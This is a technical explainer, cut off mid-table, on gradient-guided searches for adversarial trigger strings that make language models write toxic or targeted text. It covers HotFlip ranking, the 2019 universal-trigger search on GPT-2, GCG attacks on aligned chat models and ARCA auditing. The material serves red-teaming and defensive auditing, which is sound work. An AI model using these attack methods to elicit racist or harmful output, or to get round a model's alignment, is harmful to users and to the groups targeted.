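# Universal adversarial triggers and gradient-guided token search for eliciting toxic text

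## What trigger strings and training negatives are

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found a nearly nonsensical six-token string that made the language model GPT-2 write racist text even when the words after the string had nothing to do with race. Of the 100 samples they read by hand, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement.

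A trigger is a short run of tokens, found by search, that makes a model produce a chosen kind of output. Gradient-guided token search uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests the shortlist on the model. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) ran such a search on small dialogue models to test whether a system trained on friendly conversation could still insult its user. The purpose is usually defensive, since developers want to find out what a model can write before users do. There is less agreement about what to do with the strings afterwards.

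### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. He and Glass limited their technical-support chat model to the 30,000 most frequent words in its training data and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" marker, whereas GPT-2 builds rare words out of pieces. The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers learned during training. These numbers place the token at a point in a space, so we can calculate the direction from one token to another, which we can't do with the words themselves.

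Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to each score and divides by the total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy vocabulary of four words after the opening "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The model adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole continuation y after an input x is therefore a product:

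P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Researchers mostly work with its logarithm, which is a sum and easier to handle.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy model writes "all" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" appears about 8% of the time. Jurafsky and Martin explain that large models in practice use some form of sampling because greedy text is generic and repetitive.

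He and Glass started with lists of toxic target outputs and searched for inputs that would make the model produce them. Greedy decoding produced very few of the targets whatever inputs they tried, so they adopted a looser criterion for success. A target counts as hit if the model gives its words, on average, a higher probability than it gives the words of real replies in the test data. A stricter version requires every word to pass that threshold. The hit rate is the share of targets for which the search finds an input that meets the criterion.

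A hit in this sense means that the model gives the target sentence at least about the same probability as a typical reply of the same length. That is a problem, but it doesn't mean that users will often see the sentence. On the technical-support data, one of their models gave each word of a real reply a probability of about one in 51, so a seven-word insult that just meets the threshold has a probability of roughly one in a trillion, as does a typical seven-word reply.

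Perplexity puts the same average on a more readable scale. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so one in 51 is a perplexity of 51, as if the model were choosing among 51 equally likely words. Computed on an input, perplexity measures how odd that input is, and nonsense scores high. Because an unrestricted search usually returned ungrammatical inputs, He and Glass also ran some searches that required the input to be about as probable as ordinary test sentences under a separate language model. Perplexity is only a proxy for natural writing, but it seems to work reasonably well. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which tests chatbots with automatically evolved prompts, used perplexity to measure fluency. Its prompts scored as more fluent than the output of two rival attack methods, and human raters agreed.

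### Gradients and white-box access

Training a model means working out how a small change in each of its weights would alter the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one, and then nudging the weights accordingly. That list of sensitivities is a gradient. A trigger search leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Its loss is low when the target output is probable, and the question for each input token is how the loss would change if the token's embedding moved a little. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate replacement and ∇L the gradient at e, then

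change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, whereas trying every token on the technical-support model would take 30,000 forward passes for a single position in the string. The estimate is rough because it holds for small changes and swapping one token for another is a large one, so the search then tests its shortlist.

The backward pass runs through the model's weights, so it needs white-box access, meaning possession of the weights. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model with published weights. A customer using a chatbot through a chat window does not, and must find a trigger on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the chatbot. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) list access to gradients as one advantage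 that a developer's own testers have over outside attackers.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

Trigger searches grew out of work on adversarial examples. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an input that a model handles correctly and changes it slightly, so that a person would see no difference in meaning but the model gives a wrong answer. He and Glass dropped the requirement that the input stay close to an original. Their "trigger input" could be any sequence of words, because they reasoned that an assistant should not abuse a user no matter what the user types. They wanted to know whether any input would make a model do so.

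Some triggers work only in one place. An input-specific trigger depends on the particular text around it, or is itself the entire input. A universal trigger works whatever other text it is joined to, and Wallace and colleagues search for one by minimising an average:

minimise, over trigger strings s, the average over texts t of L(ỹ, f(s; t))

Here f is the model, (s; t) is the trigger s joined to a text t, and ỹ is the output the attacker wants. The paper's plainest example, which does not involve toxicity, is an attack on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one classifier label as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which that sentence had originally followed from the first.

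Universality makes a trigger more dangerous because one person with white-box access can find it and anyone can then paste it. Wallace and colleagues also value universality for analysis, because a string that works next to any text points to a general pattern in what the model has learned, while an input-specific attack may expose only a quirk of one sentence.

### Judging whether a text is toxic

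A search with a fixed list of target outputs does not need a judge while it runs, because whoever wrote the list has already decided which outputs count as harmful. Those decisions can be disputed. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) includes a "malicious" target that merely tells the user that he has no money. When the model writes freely, a person or a program has to judge the output.

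Human raters are the usual reference for toxicity, and they disagree. For *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three games researchers labelled the same 100 chat messages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A language model agreed with them about as well, at 0.53. Professional training may not help much, since the 30 psychologists and psychotherapists who rated the toxicity of replies for *How Toxic Can You Get?* also reached moderate agreement.

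Classifiers are cheaper. For years the standard one was Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, but its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and language models are replacing it. Language models make systematic errors. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million news comments that crowd raters had already labelled. Among comments the crowd called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. This bias looks worrying for this subject because insults aimed at a user nearly always contain a "you", although Yue and Vance did not find it in dialogues between people and chatbots. Perez and colleagues worry more about toxic replies that the classifier misses. People can remove false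 alarms afterwards, but they won't see the missed replies and may therefore overlook a whole type of failure.

Word lists are the crudest way to detect offensive text. Perez and colleagues identified the phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot. Their classifier rated 82.2% of the replies containing "an idiot" as offensive, but only 47.6% of those containing "this joke", so a filter on "this joke" would block more inoffensive replies than offensive ones. Word lists also miss insults made of ordinary words.

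### Training negatives

Ordinary training shows a model good text and raises its probability. A training negative is an input paired with a bad output that training makes less likely. A trigger and the toxic text it elicits form such a pair ready-made. One way to train on it is the unlikelihood loss, which comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. For a bad output y after an input x it is

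L = −Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A token of the bad output adds 2.3 to the loss if its probability is 0.9 but only 0.01 if its probability is 0.01, so there is little to gain from making an improbable token even less likely. Welleck and colleagues were trying to reduce repetition, not toxicity. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in their baseline model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

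Wallace and colleagues use the same sum for attack, minimising it with the sign reversed. They change the trigger's tokens to make racist text more probable, whereas a defender would change the model's weights to make it less probable. He and Glass use a closely related objective in negative training, their method of finding bad input-output pairs and fine-tuning the model against them. Their objective directly lowers the log-probability of the bad output.

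Preference training also makes bad replies less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, in which each training example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one. The update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Models given this kind of training to be helpful and avoid harmful output are called aligned models.

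### The dispute

Making bad text less likely is therefore routine. People disagree about whether it is worth finding strings that no user would type and training against them. Finding a trigger takes computation, and suppressing its output takes more. This work helps ordinary users only if making a model less likely to insult someone after gibberish also makes it less likely to do so after a normal sentence. Otherwise, the string has exposed only brittleness, a failure on odd inputs that is weak evidence about behaviour on ordinary ones.

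He and Glass hold that the strings are useful training negatives, from which a model can learn what not to say. The view that nonsense strings only show brittleness draws on Perez and colleagues, who want test cases in well-formed language because those represent the failures users may meet. A third view is that the search is sound but should return natural triggers, strings that read like something a person might write. Wallace and colleagues themselves asked for grammatical triggers. These views overlap, since Perez and colleagues also suggest unlikelihood training on the failures their well-formed questions uncover, and they encourage developers to build white-box searches that produce more realistic inputs.

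## How gradients guide a search over tokens

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸, strings of six tokens. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need roughly 500 billion years to test them all. He and Glass tested every possible input, but only for a toy model that read six characters from an alphabet of 33, or about 1.3 billion inputs. Under greedy decoding, none of them made the toy model write any of 500 malicious targets. Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a real vocabulary, so when a faster search finds no trigger, one may still exist.

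The usual alternative is to start with some string and improve it one token at a time. This is still slow by brute force. Testing every token once at each of six positions takes 6 × 50,257 = 301,542 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output probabilities). One round is rarely enough, because the best token for the first position depends on the other five, which the search has since changed. Each test of a universal trigger also takes more computation, because the model has to run on a whole batch of texts.

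### The HotFlip approximation

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way to rank replacements that takes little computation. They attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. In one article, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

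Their ranking rests on a first-order Taylor approximation, the standard way to estimate a function near a point where we know its value and slope. For a current embedding e and a candidate e′, it gives

L(e′) = L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L + remainder

For small moves, the remainder shrinks with the square of the distance between e and e′, so we can ignore it when the two are close enough. That leaves the estimate (e′ − e) · ∇L, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a trigger search, we look for the e′ that makes this estimate most negative.

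Ebrahimi and colleagues reach the same score through one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. Models normally look up a token's embedding in a table, and we can't differentiate a lookup. As *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate particular features inside a language model, explains, multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding, and we can differentiate a multiplication. Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. If x is the one-hot vector, the estimated change in loss is therefore

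∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

By the chain rule, each derivative is the dot product of that token's embedding with ∇L, so subtracting the derivative for token a from the one for token b again gives (e_b − e_a) · ∇L.

The term that involves the current token is the same for every candidate, so the ranking needs only e′ · ∇L. For GPT-2 that means 50,257 dot products per position, which can be done as one matrix multiplication. Wallace and colleagues note that this takes less computation than a forward pass for every model they attacked. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to rank all 301,542 possible swaps.

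Ebrahimi and colleagues relied on these estimates throughout. To choose several changes in a row, they recomputed the gradient after each change, added up the estimated effects and kept the ten best sequences. They changed at most 10% of an article's characters, and for more than 90% of articles they made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. This goal was fairly easy because any of three wrong topics would do. Making a language model write a particular kind of sentence is much harder, and later searches check the estimates against the model.

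### Why searches re-test the shortlist

A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, x and y, and that the loss is

L(x, y) = (x − 2)² + (y − 1)²

The current token sits at (1, 0), where the loss is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). The vocabulary offers three replacements.

| Candidate | Embedding | Move from (1, 0) | Estimated change in loss | True loss | True change |
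|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | −8 | 4 | +2 |
| B | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | −3 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| C | (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | +1 | 4.25 | +2.25 |

A has the best estimate by a wide margin. It lies in the right direction but too far away, so the loss falls at first along the path from (1, 0) to A and then rises. The estimated change of −8 is impossible, because it would take the loss from 2 to −6 and this loss can't go below 0. A search that accepted A based on the gradient alone would double the loss. A search with a shortlist of two runs the model on A and B to compute their true losses, and keeps B.

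In the example, this saves only the forward pass for C. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a shortlist of 100 tokens, it saves 50,157 forward passes at each position.

The shortlist can leave out good tokens, because the search never tests a token ranked 101st or lower. The ranking is also biased, because a dot product grows with the length of the candidate's embedding. Tokens far from the current one therefore tend to get extreme scores, and the approximation is least reliable for those tokens. This is one reason ARCA, the search method in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), averages gradients taken at several randomly chosen tokens.

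### The 2019 trigger search

Wallace and colleagues combined the HotFlip ranking with re-testing and with the average over many texts that a universal trigger requires. Their search runs as follows:

1. Choose the length of the trigger and fill it with a neutral token. For GPT-2 they started with six copies of "a".
2. Join the trigger to every text in a batch, run the model and compute the loss. A backward pass then gives a gradient for each trigger position on each text, and the search averages these over the batch.
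3. At each position, score the whole vocabulary against the averaged gradient and keep the k tokens with the lowest estimates.
4. Go through the positions from left to right. At each one, put in the k candidates in turn, run the model on the batch to get the true loss, and keep the strings that do best.
5. Take a new batch and start again from step 2, until the trigger settles.

The averaging in step 2 makes the trigger universal. If a token lowers the loss next to one text and raises it next to another, the two effects cancel, so the tokens that rank highest are those that lower the loss next to most texts.

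Step 4 is a beam search, and the beam size is the number of strings it keeps. For example, with a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates, the search extends each of five strings in 20 ways, tests the resulting 100 and carries the best five to the next position. A token that looks mediocre by itself can then stay in the search long enough to combine well with a later one. Wallace and colleagues found that a larger beam size improved their attacks on question-answering models considerably but made little or no difference for classifiers.

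Because their computing power was limited, Wallace et al. used only 100 candidates and a beam size of 1 for GPT-2, so the search kept only the best string at each position. A pass over the six positions takes 600 tests, about one five-hundredth of the number brute force would need. They suspected that larger values would have found stronger triggers, so their GPT-2 result probably understates what the method can do.

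Longer triggers are more effective but easier to notice. On a film-review classifier with about 86% accuracy on positive reviews, a one-word trigger cut that accuracy to 46%, a three-word trigger to 29% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The starting point of the search hardly matters. Starting with the token nearest the centre of all the embeddings worked about as well as repeating a filler word, and several random starts ended at similar losses. Wallace and colleagues take this to mean that a model has many effective triggers, which would make it hard to remove them one by one.

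GPT-2's tokens are often pieces of words, so swapping one can produce a string that splits into different tokens when it is tokenized again. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger back to text after each replacement and retokenized it. With strings this short, the problem rarely affected the search.

### The loss for toxic text and the GPT-2 result

For a classifier, the loss is simply the usual training loss for the label the attacker wants. Free text needs something looser. GPT-2 continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger can make it produce one exact sentence after every possible input. Wallace and colleagues aimed for text that resembles a set of target outputs, and minimised

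L(s) = average over y and t of Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | s, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

where s is the trigger, t is the user's text and y is a target output with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. This is the unlikelihood loss with its sign reversed, so it falls as the target's tokens become more probable.

Compared with the more common −log p, Wallace and colleagues' loss gives a search more reason to strengthen target tokens that are already likely. If a trigger raises one target token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, their loss falls by only 0.01, while −log p falls by 0.69. If the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, their loss falls by 0.69 and −log p by 0.12. A search that uses their loss can therefore neglect tokens that are hard to elicit. That seems acceptable when any similar text will do, but the loss would be a poor choice for eliciting an exact sentence.

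"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" first used racist tweets as the targets and non-racist tweets as the users' texts. Later, thirty short racist statements that the researchers wrote themselves, with no user text, gave similar results. An attacker, or a developer running the same test, therefore doesn't need a large collection of toxic text.

Wallace and colleagues found their string by searching on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The string ends in the name of a racial group, and they drew 100 samples with it as the only input. By their count, 98% were racial or offensive, including 63% that were explicitly racist. With the group name alone as input, 2% of 100 samples were explicitly racist, so most of the effect comes from the nonsense text before the name. Replacing the name with that of another group still produced egregious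 text.

Wallace and colleagues generated their samples with top-k sampling, which limited each choice to the model's ten most probable tokens, so the racist samples did not come from rare draws. Their string changed what GPT-2 usually wrote. This is more serious than a hit in He and Glass's sense, which can concern a sentence with a probability of one in a trillion.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The 100 samples followed the trigger alone, so the 63% doesn't measure how well the string works in front of a user's own words. The paper prints only a few samples of that case. The paper also labels 63% of the samples racist, 20% racial but not offensive, 25% offensive but not racist and 2% neither, which totals 110%. If the 63% and the 98% are right, the two middle groups should total 35%, not 45%. An error of this size can't explain the contrast with the 2% for the group name, though Wallace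 and colleagues concede that such labels are highly subjective.

### Related searches

He and Glass had published a similar search a year earlier. They called it gibbs-enum because it resembles Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that redraws one variable at a time and holds the others fixed. Gibbs-enum looks for one input that produces one target, so it has no batch of texts to average over. It starts from a random string of words. At the first position, it uses the gradient to pick the 100 words estimated to lower the loss most, runs the model on each and keeps any that lowers the loss. It repeats this with a fresh gradient at each later position to complete one sweep. The search stops when a sweep brings no improvement or after 50 sweeps. He and Glass ran it from ten random starts and kept the best result.

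For a fifteen-word input, the longest He and Glass's models accepted, a sweep takes 15 backward passes and 1,500 forward passes. Trying the whole 30,000-word vocabulary at each position would take 450,000 forward passes. They also varied the settings to see how much the shortlist limited the search. More candidates and more restarts both helped at first, but the success rate soon levelled off at around 60% on their test list, so a much longer shortlist would have made little difference.

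If a search finds no trigger for an insult, either none exists or the search missed it. To measure how often the search misses, He and Glass collected 500 harmless replies that their technical-support models had given to real inputs, so they knew an input existed for each one. Gibbs-enum found an input for 65% of these replies on one model and 82.8% on another. Because it missed about a third of the replies on the first model and about a sixth on the second, its failure on a toxic target doesn't show that no trigger exists.

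He and Glass also use a different loss from Wallace and colleagues. They minimise the average of −log p over the words of the target, but once a word passes the probability threshold, they multiply its term by a small number so that the search concentrates on the words still below the threshold. This fits their stricter criterion, which requires every word of an insult to pass. They wanted to elicit particular sentences, whereas Wallace and colleagues wanted a general kind of content.

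The next version had nothing to do with attacks. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to find out what language models had learned before anyone trained them for a specific task. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in blanks. To test whether such a model can judge a film review, they gave it the review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and checked whether it filled the blank with a word that suited a positive or a negative review. The search chose the trigger tokens to make the correct answers as probable as possible. For a given position it took the top k tokens by

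e′ · ∇ log p(correct answer | review and trigger)

and then re-tested them with k forward passes. This is the HotFlip ranking with the sign turned round, because the aim is to raise a probability. Shin and colleagues used one batch of examples to draw up the shortlist and another to choose from it, which guards against tokens that suit only the first batch.

With these triggers, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. BERT classified 82.3% correctly with the triggers and 63.2% with the handwritten prompt. The best trigger for RoBERTa was a jumble of words, most of them unrelated to films, so the same kind of search produces nonsense even when it is used for the benign purpose of getting correct answers. This suggests that toxic triggers look odd more because the search does not favor grammatical strings than because the targets are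 toxic.

AutoPrompt picks a position in advance and tests candidates only there. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which pools the shortlists from all positions, tests a random sample of single-token swaps from the pool and makes the swap that lowers the loss most. With the same number of forward passes per step, GCG made the chat model Vicuna produce the exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

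### Continuous relaxation

All these methods search over real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Another approach, continuous relaxation, may seem simpler because it follows the gradient directly, as attacks on image classifiers do. An image is a grid of numbers, and it remains an image if each number changes slightly. For text, continuous relaxation treats the embeddings as free numbers, adjusts them to lower the loss until the model produces the target, and then replaces each embedding with a nearby token.

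Before designing gibbs-enum, Tianxing He and James Glass tried letting the input embeddings vary continuously. The inputs they found made the model produce 95% of the harmless test replies and 7.2% of the malicious ones by greedy decoding. But these embeddings did not correspond to any words, so no user could type them.

In a separate run they tried to keep the inputs close to real words. They optimised the one-hot vectors in place of the embeddings, kept every entry between 0 and 1, and added a penalty for each position:

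penalty = (sum of all entries) − 2 × (largest entry)

For a one-hot vector the penalty is 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest value possible. For a vector with two entries of 0.5 it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty pushes each position towards a single word. With the penalty, the model still produced 63.4% of the harmless replies and 1.7% of the malicious ones. He and Glass then set the largest entry at each position to 1 and all the others to 0, so that the input consisted of real words. The model then produced none of the replies on either list. One input that had produced an order to the user now produced a bland fragment.

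This is surprising because the vectors were already very close to one-hot before the final rounding. He and Glass traced the cause by comparing the model's internal state with and without the rounding. Their models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads words one at a time and carries a summary forward. The rounding changed the input only a little at each word, but the differences built up in the summary, and by the end of the input the model was in a quite different state.

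Relaxation would have worked in the two-dimensional example above, because the lowest point of the loss is (2, 1) and the nearest token, B, is the right answer. That loss is a smooth bowl with a single input position. A real model's loss is far more irregular, and errors compound across up to fifteen positions. An optimiser that can choose any point will also settle on many that lose their effect after the slightest shift.

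Wallace and colleagues also tried moving each trigger embedding a short distance against the gradient and, after each move, replacing it with the embedding of the nearest real token. This method converged more slowly than the HotFlip ranking, and they dropped it.

### The Gumbel-softmax trick

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced a better way to relax the problem, called GBDA. It optimises a table of scores, with a row for each position and a column for each token, rather than a single string. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, from which we can draw as many strings as we like. GBDA adjusts the scores so that these strings usually fool the model.

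The difficulty is that drawing a token is an abrupt choice. If we nudge the scores slightly, the draw usually stays the same and occasionally jumps to another token, and neither case gives a useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax trick gets round this in two steps. The first is to add random noise g, from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, to each score θ. Taking the token with the highest total is then exactly equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. The second is to replace "take the highest" with a softer rule:

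weight of token j = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ) / T)

T is a temperature. Suppose three tokens have totals of 2.3, 1.9 and −0.2. At T = 1 their weights are 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05, and at T = 0.1 they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0. The model receives the weighted average of the three tokens' embeddings. At a low temperature this average is close to the embedding of a real token. A high temperature blends the embeddings but makes the loss vary smoothly with the scores. Since the noise doesn't depend on the scores, the search can compute the gradient through the formula and use it to improve the scores.

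During the search, the model receives blends of tokens, so a low loss doesn't guarantee success with real tokens. Guo and colleagues therefore draw actual strings from the finished table and test each on the model until one works or they reach a limit. A HotFlip shortlist needs the same re-testing. Because every part of the calculation is differentiable, Guo and colleagues could also add penalties for changes in meaning and for text to which a language model assigns low probability.

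On a news-topic task, GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from about 95% to 2.5%. It probably succeeds where He and Glass's relaxation failed partly because the noise keeps changing during the search, so a table has to work for many slightly different blends rather than just one. Guo and colleagues also had an easier task, since they were altering existing articles and needed only a wrong label.

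The relaxation does poorly on harder goals. When Zou and colleagues tried to elicit exact target strings from Vicuna, GBDA elicited none. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) suggest this may be because the gap between a blend and a real token has a bigger effect in a very large, well-aligned model. Searches that stay with real tokens have so far worked better for eliciting specific text.

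### The cost of the gradient step

GCG uses the gradient to save computation, and it saves so much that the rest of the search now accounts for most of the work. According to Zhao and colleagues, one GCG step uses one forward and one backward pass to choose the candidates, then 512 forward passes to test them. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the work. On a single A100, a data-centre GPU, a step against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model took 9.2 seconds, so a run of 500 steps takes about 77 minutes.

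A small model, in this case GPT-2, can reduce the computation needed for testing by scoring all the candidates first, so that only the most promising go to the large model. Before each cut, both models score a small random sample of the candidates. The more closely their rankings agree, the fewer candidates the large model has to test. This reduced the time per step to 2.6 seconds with no loss of success. The same method made AutoPrompt 1.8 times as fast.

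How much the gradient helps depends on the size of the vocabulary. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) includes an experiment with GCG on a vocabulary of only two tokens. A shortlist of two contains the whole vocabulary, so the gradient's ranking makes no difference until the shortlist is cut to one token per position. With 50,257 tokens, the gradient reduces the work almost entirely by letting the search skip the roughly fifty thousand tokens outside the shortlist.

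Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, skip the backward pass during the search. They first record gradients from ordinary runs, along with the model's activations at an intermediate layer. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from these activations, which the search can compute with only part of a forward pass. The search uses the predicted gradient only to propose tokens, and still uses the true loss to choose which swap to make.

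With predicted gradients, a token search processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. The gradient step had therefore been taking between a third and two thirds of the running time, far more than in Zhao and colleagues' accounting, so Ciosek and colleagues were probably testing far fewer candidates per step. The success rate hardly changed. On Qwen 2.5, for instance, the search succeeded on 50.9% of prompts with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones, a difference well within the margin of error. A rough gradient seems to be good enough for shortlisting candidates when the model is then used to choose among them. The method still needs white-box access, because the formula has to be fitted to real gradients and may need refitting for a new model or target.

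## Searching for a prompt and its toxic output together

Gibbs-enum and the GPT-2 trigger search both start from existing toxic texts. However, a developer auditing a model often knows only the kind of failure to look for, such as a harmless prompt about a public figure that the model completes with a slur. Jones and colleagues framed the search for such failures as an optimisation problem over both the prompt and the output. Their algorithm is called autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent (ARCA).

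### The auditing objective

An auditing objective φ(x, o) scores a prompt x and an output o, and the score is high when the pair shows the behaviour the auditor is looking for. To find a prompt for one known output, φ is 1 if o is that output and 0 otherwise. To find toxic surprises, φ adds a score for how harmless the prompt is to a score for how toxic the output is. The problem is then

maximise φ(x, o) over all x and o, subject to f(x) = o

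where f(x) is the model's greedy completion of x. Without the constraint the answer would be useless, because any harmless prompt paired with any insult would score well, whether or not the model would ever connect them.

Gradients can't handle the constraint. A small change to the input either leaves a greedy choice alone or flips it abruptly. Jones and colleagues therefore drop the constraint and reward the search for making the output probable:

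maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The weight λ sets how much this matters relative to φ. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, the original constraint holds automatically, because each token's probability must then also exceed 0.5, so no other token can be more probable. Much less probable outputs often satisfy it too. Three tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of only 0.027, but greedy decoding still produces them if every alternative at each step is below 0.3. The search checks f(x) = o directly after each update and returns only pairs that pass.

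A joint search can put a toxic word into the output first and then look for a prompt that leads to it. We could instead search over prompts alone and score φ(x, f(x)), since a prompt x determines its greedy completion f(x). But when the behaviour is rare, almost every change to the prompt gives another harmless completion, so the score hardly changes.

### How ARCA updates a token

ARCA starts with random tokens in both the prompt and the output. It goes through the positions in turn, replacing each token with the best one it can find while the others stay fixed. Like the earlier searches, it ranks the whole vocabulary with a rough estimate and then re-tests a shortlist. The new difficulty is ranking output tokens.

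The log-probability of the output is a sum with one term per token. If we put a candidate v at position i of an n-token output, the terms before position i don't change. The remaining terms are

log p(v | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁) + log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

The first part measures how likely the model is to produce v after the preceding text, and the second measures how likely it is to produce the rest of the output after v. The gradient with respect to v's embedding covers only the second part, because the model takes v as input only there. In the first part, v only determines which output probability we look up. At the last position, nothing follows v, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero.

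Suppose the output has two tokens and the search is choosing the first.

| Candidate | Its probability after the prompt | Probability of the second token after it | Probability of the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

A gradient can at best estimate the third column, so a search guided by it would favour A, even though B makes the output more than 600 times as probable.

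ARCA splits the score accordingly. It computes the first part, the autoregressive term, exactly, since a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at position i. It estimates everything else, including φ, with a linear term. The ranking score for v is

λ log p(v | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁) + e_v · ḡ

where e_v is the embedding of v and ḡ is an average gradient. To get ḡ, ARCA puts several randomly chosen tokens at position i, takes the gradient of φ plus the weighted second part at each, and averages the results. AutoPrompt and the 2019 trigger search use one gradient, taken at the current token, which is a poor guide to distant tokens. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps with this and also reduces noise. It adds little to the running time because all the gradients come from one batched backward pass.

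ARCA then runs the model on the candidates with the highest scores and keeps the one with the highest true objective. In the experiments, it used 32 gradients and 32 candidates, the most that reliably fit in GPU memory, and made at most 50 sweeps. With three tokens in the prompt and three in the output, a run computes the true objective up to 50 × 6 × 32 = 9,600 times.

Prompt tokens need no autoregressive term. The basic objective doesn't include the prompt's probability, and every output token comes after the prompt, so the gradient covers every term that a prompt token affects. An auditor can add a perplexity term to the objective to get more natural prompts.

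### Finding prompts for known toxic comments

The simplest test fixes the output and searches only for a prompt. Jones and colleagues took their targets from CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles that people rated for toxicity. Starting from 1.8 million comments, they kept those that at least half of the annotators found toxic and grouped the short ones by length. This gave 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. They searched for prompts of two to eight tokens and ran each method five times per target.

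They audited GPT-2, in its 762-million-parameter version, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They did not let the prompt share tokens with the target, because language models tend to repeat text from their input, so a prompt that contained the insult would reveal very little.

ARCA nearly always beat AutoPrompt and GBDA on both models, and its relative lead was largest on the longer targets. But on three-token targets, all three methods failed more than half the time. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because some targets may not be the greedy completion of any prompt. The paper therefore also reports a normalised success rate, which counts only the targets that any run of any method reached. On GPT-2's three-token targets, averaged over prompt lengths, the normalised rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

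ARCA's normalised rate of 58% is its share of the targets that at least one of the three methods reached. If the methods together had reached 40 targets out of 100, for example, ARCA would have succeeded on about 23% of the full list. Normalising is fair for comparing the methods, but it overstates how well they all work as auditing tools, because it removes the reachable targets that every method missed along with the impossible ones.

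The output is fixed here, so the autoregressive term has no effect. ARCA's large lead over AutoPrompt comes entirely from a small change, averaging gradients.

A second test used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022 as targets. The success rates below are not normalised.

| Model and permitted prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
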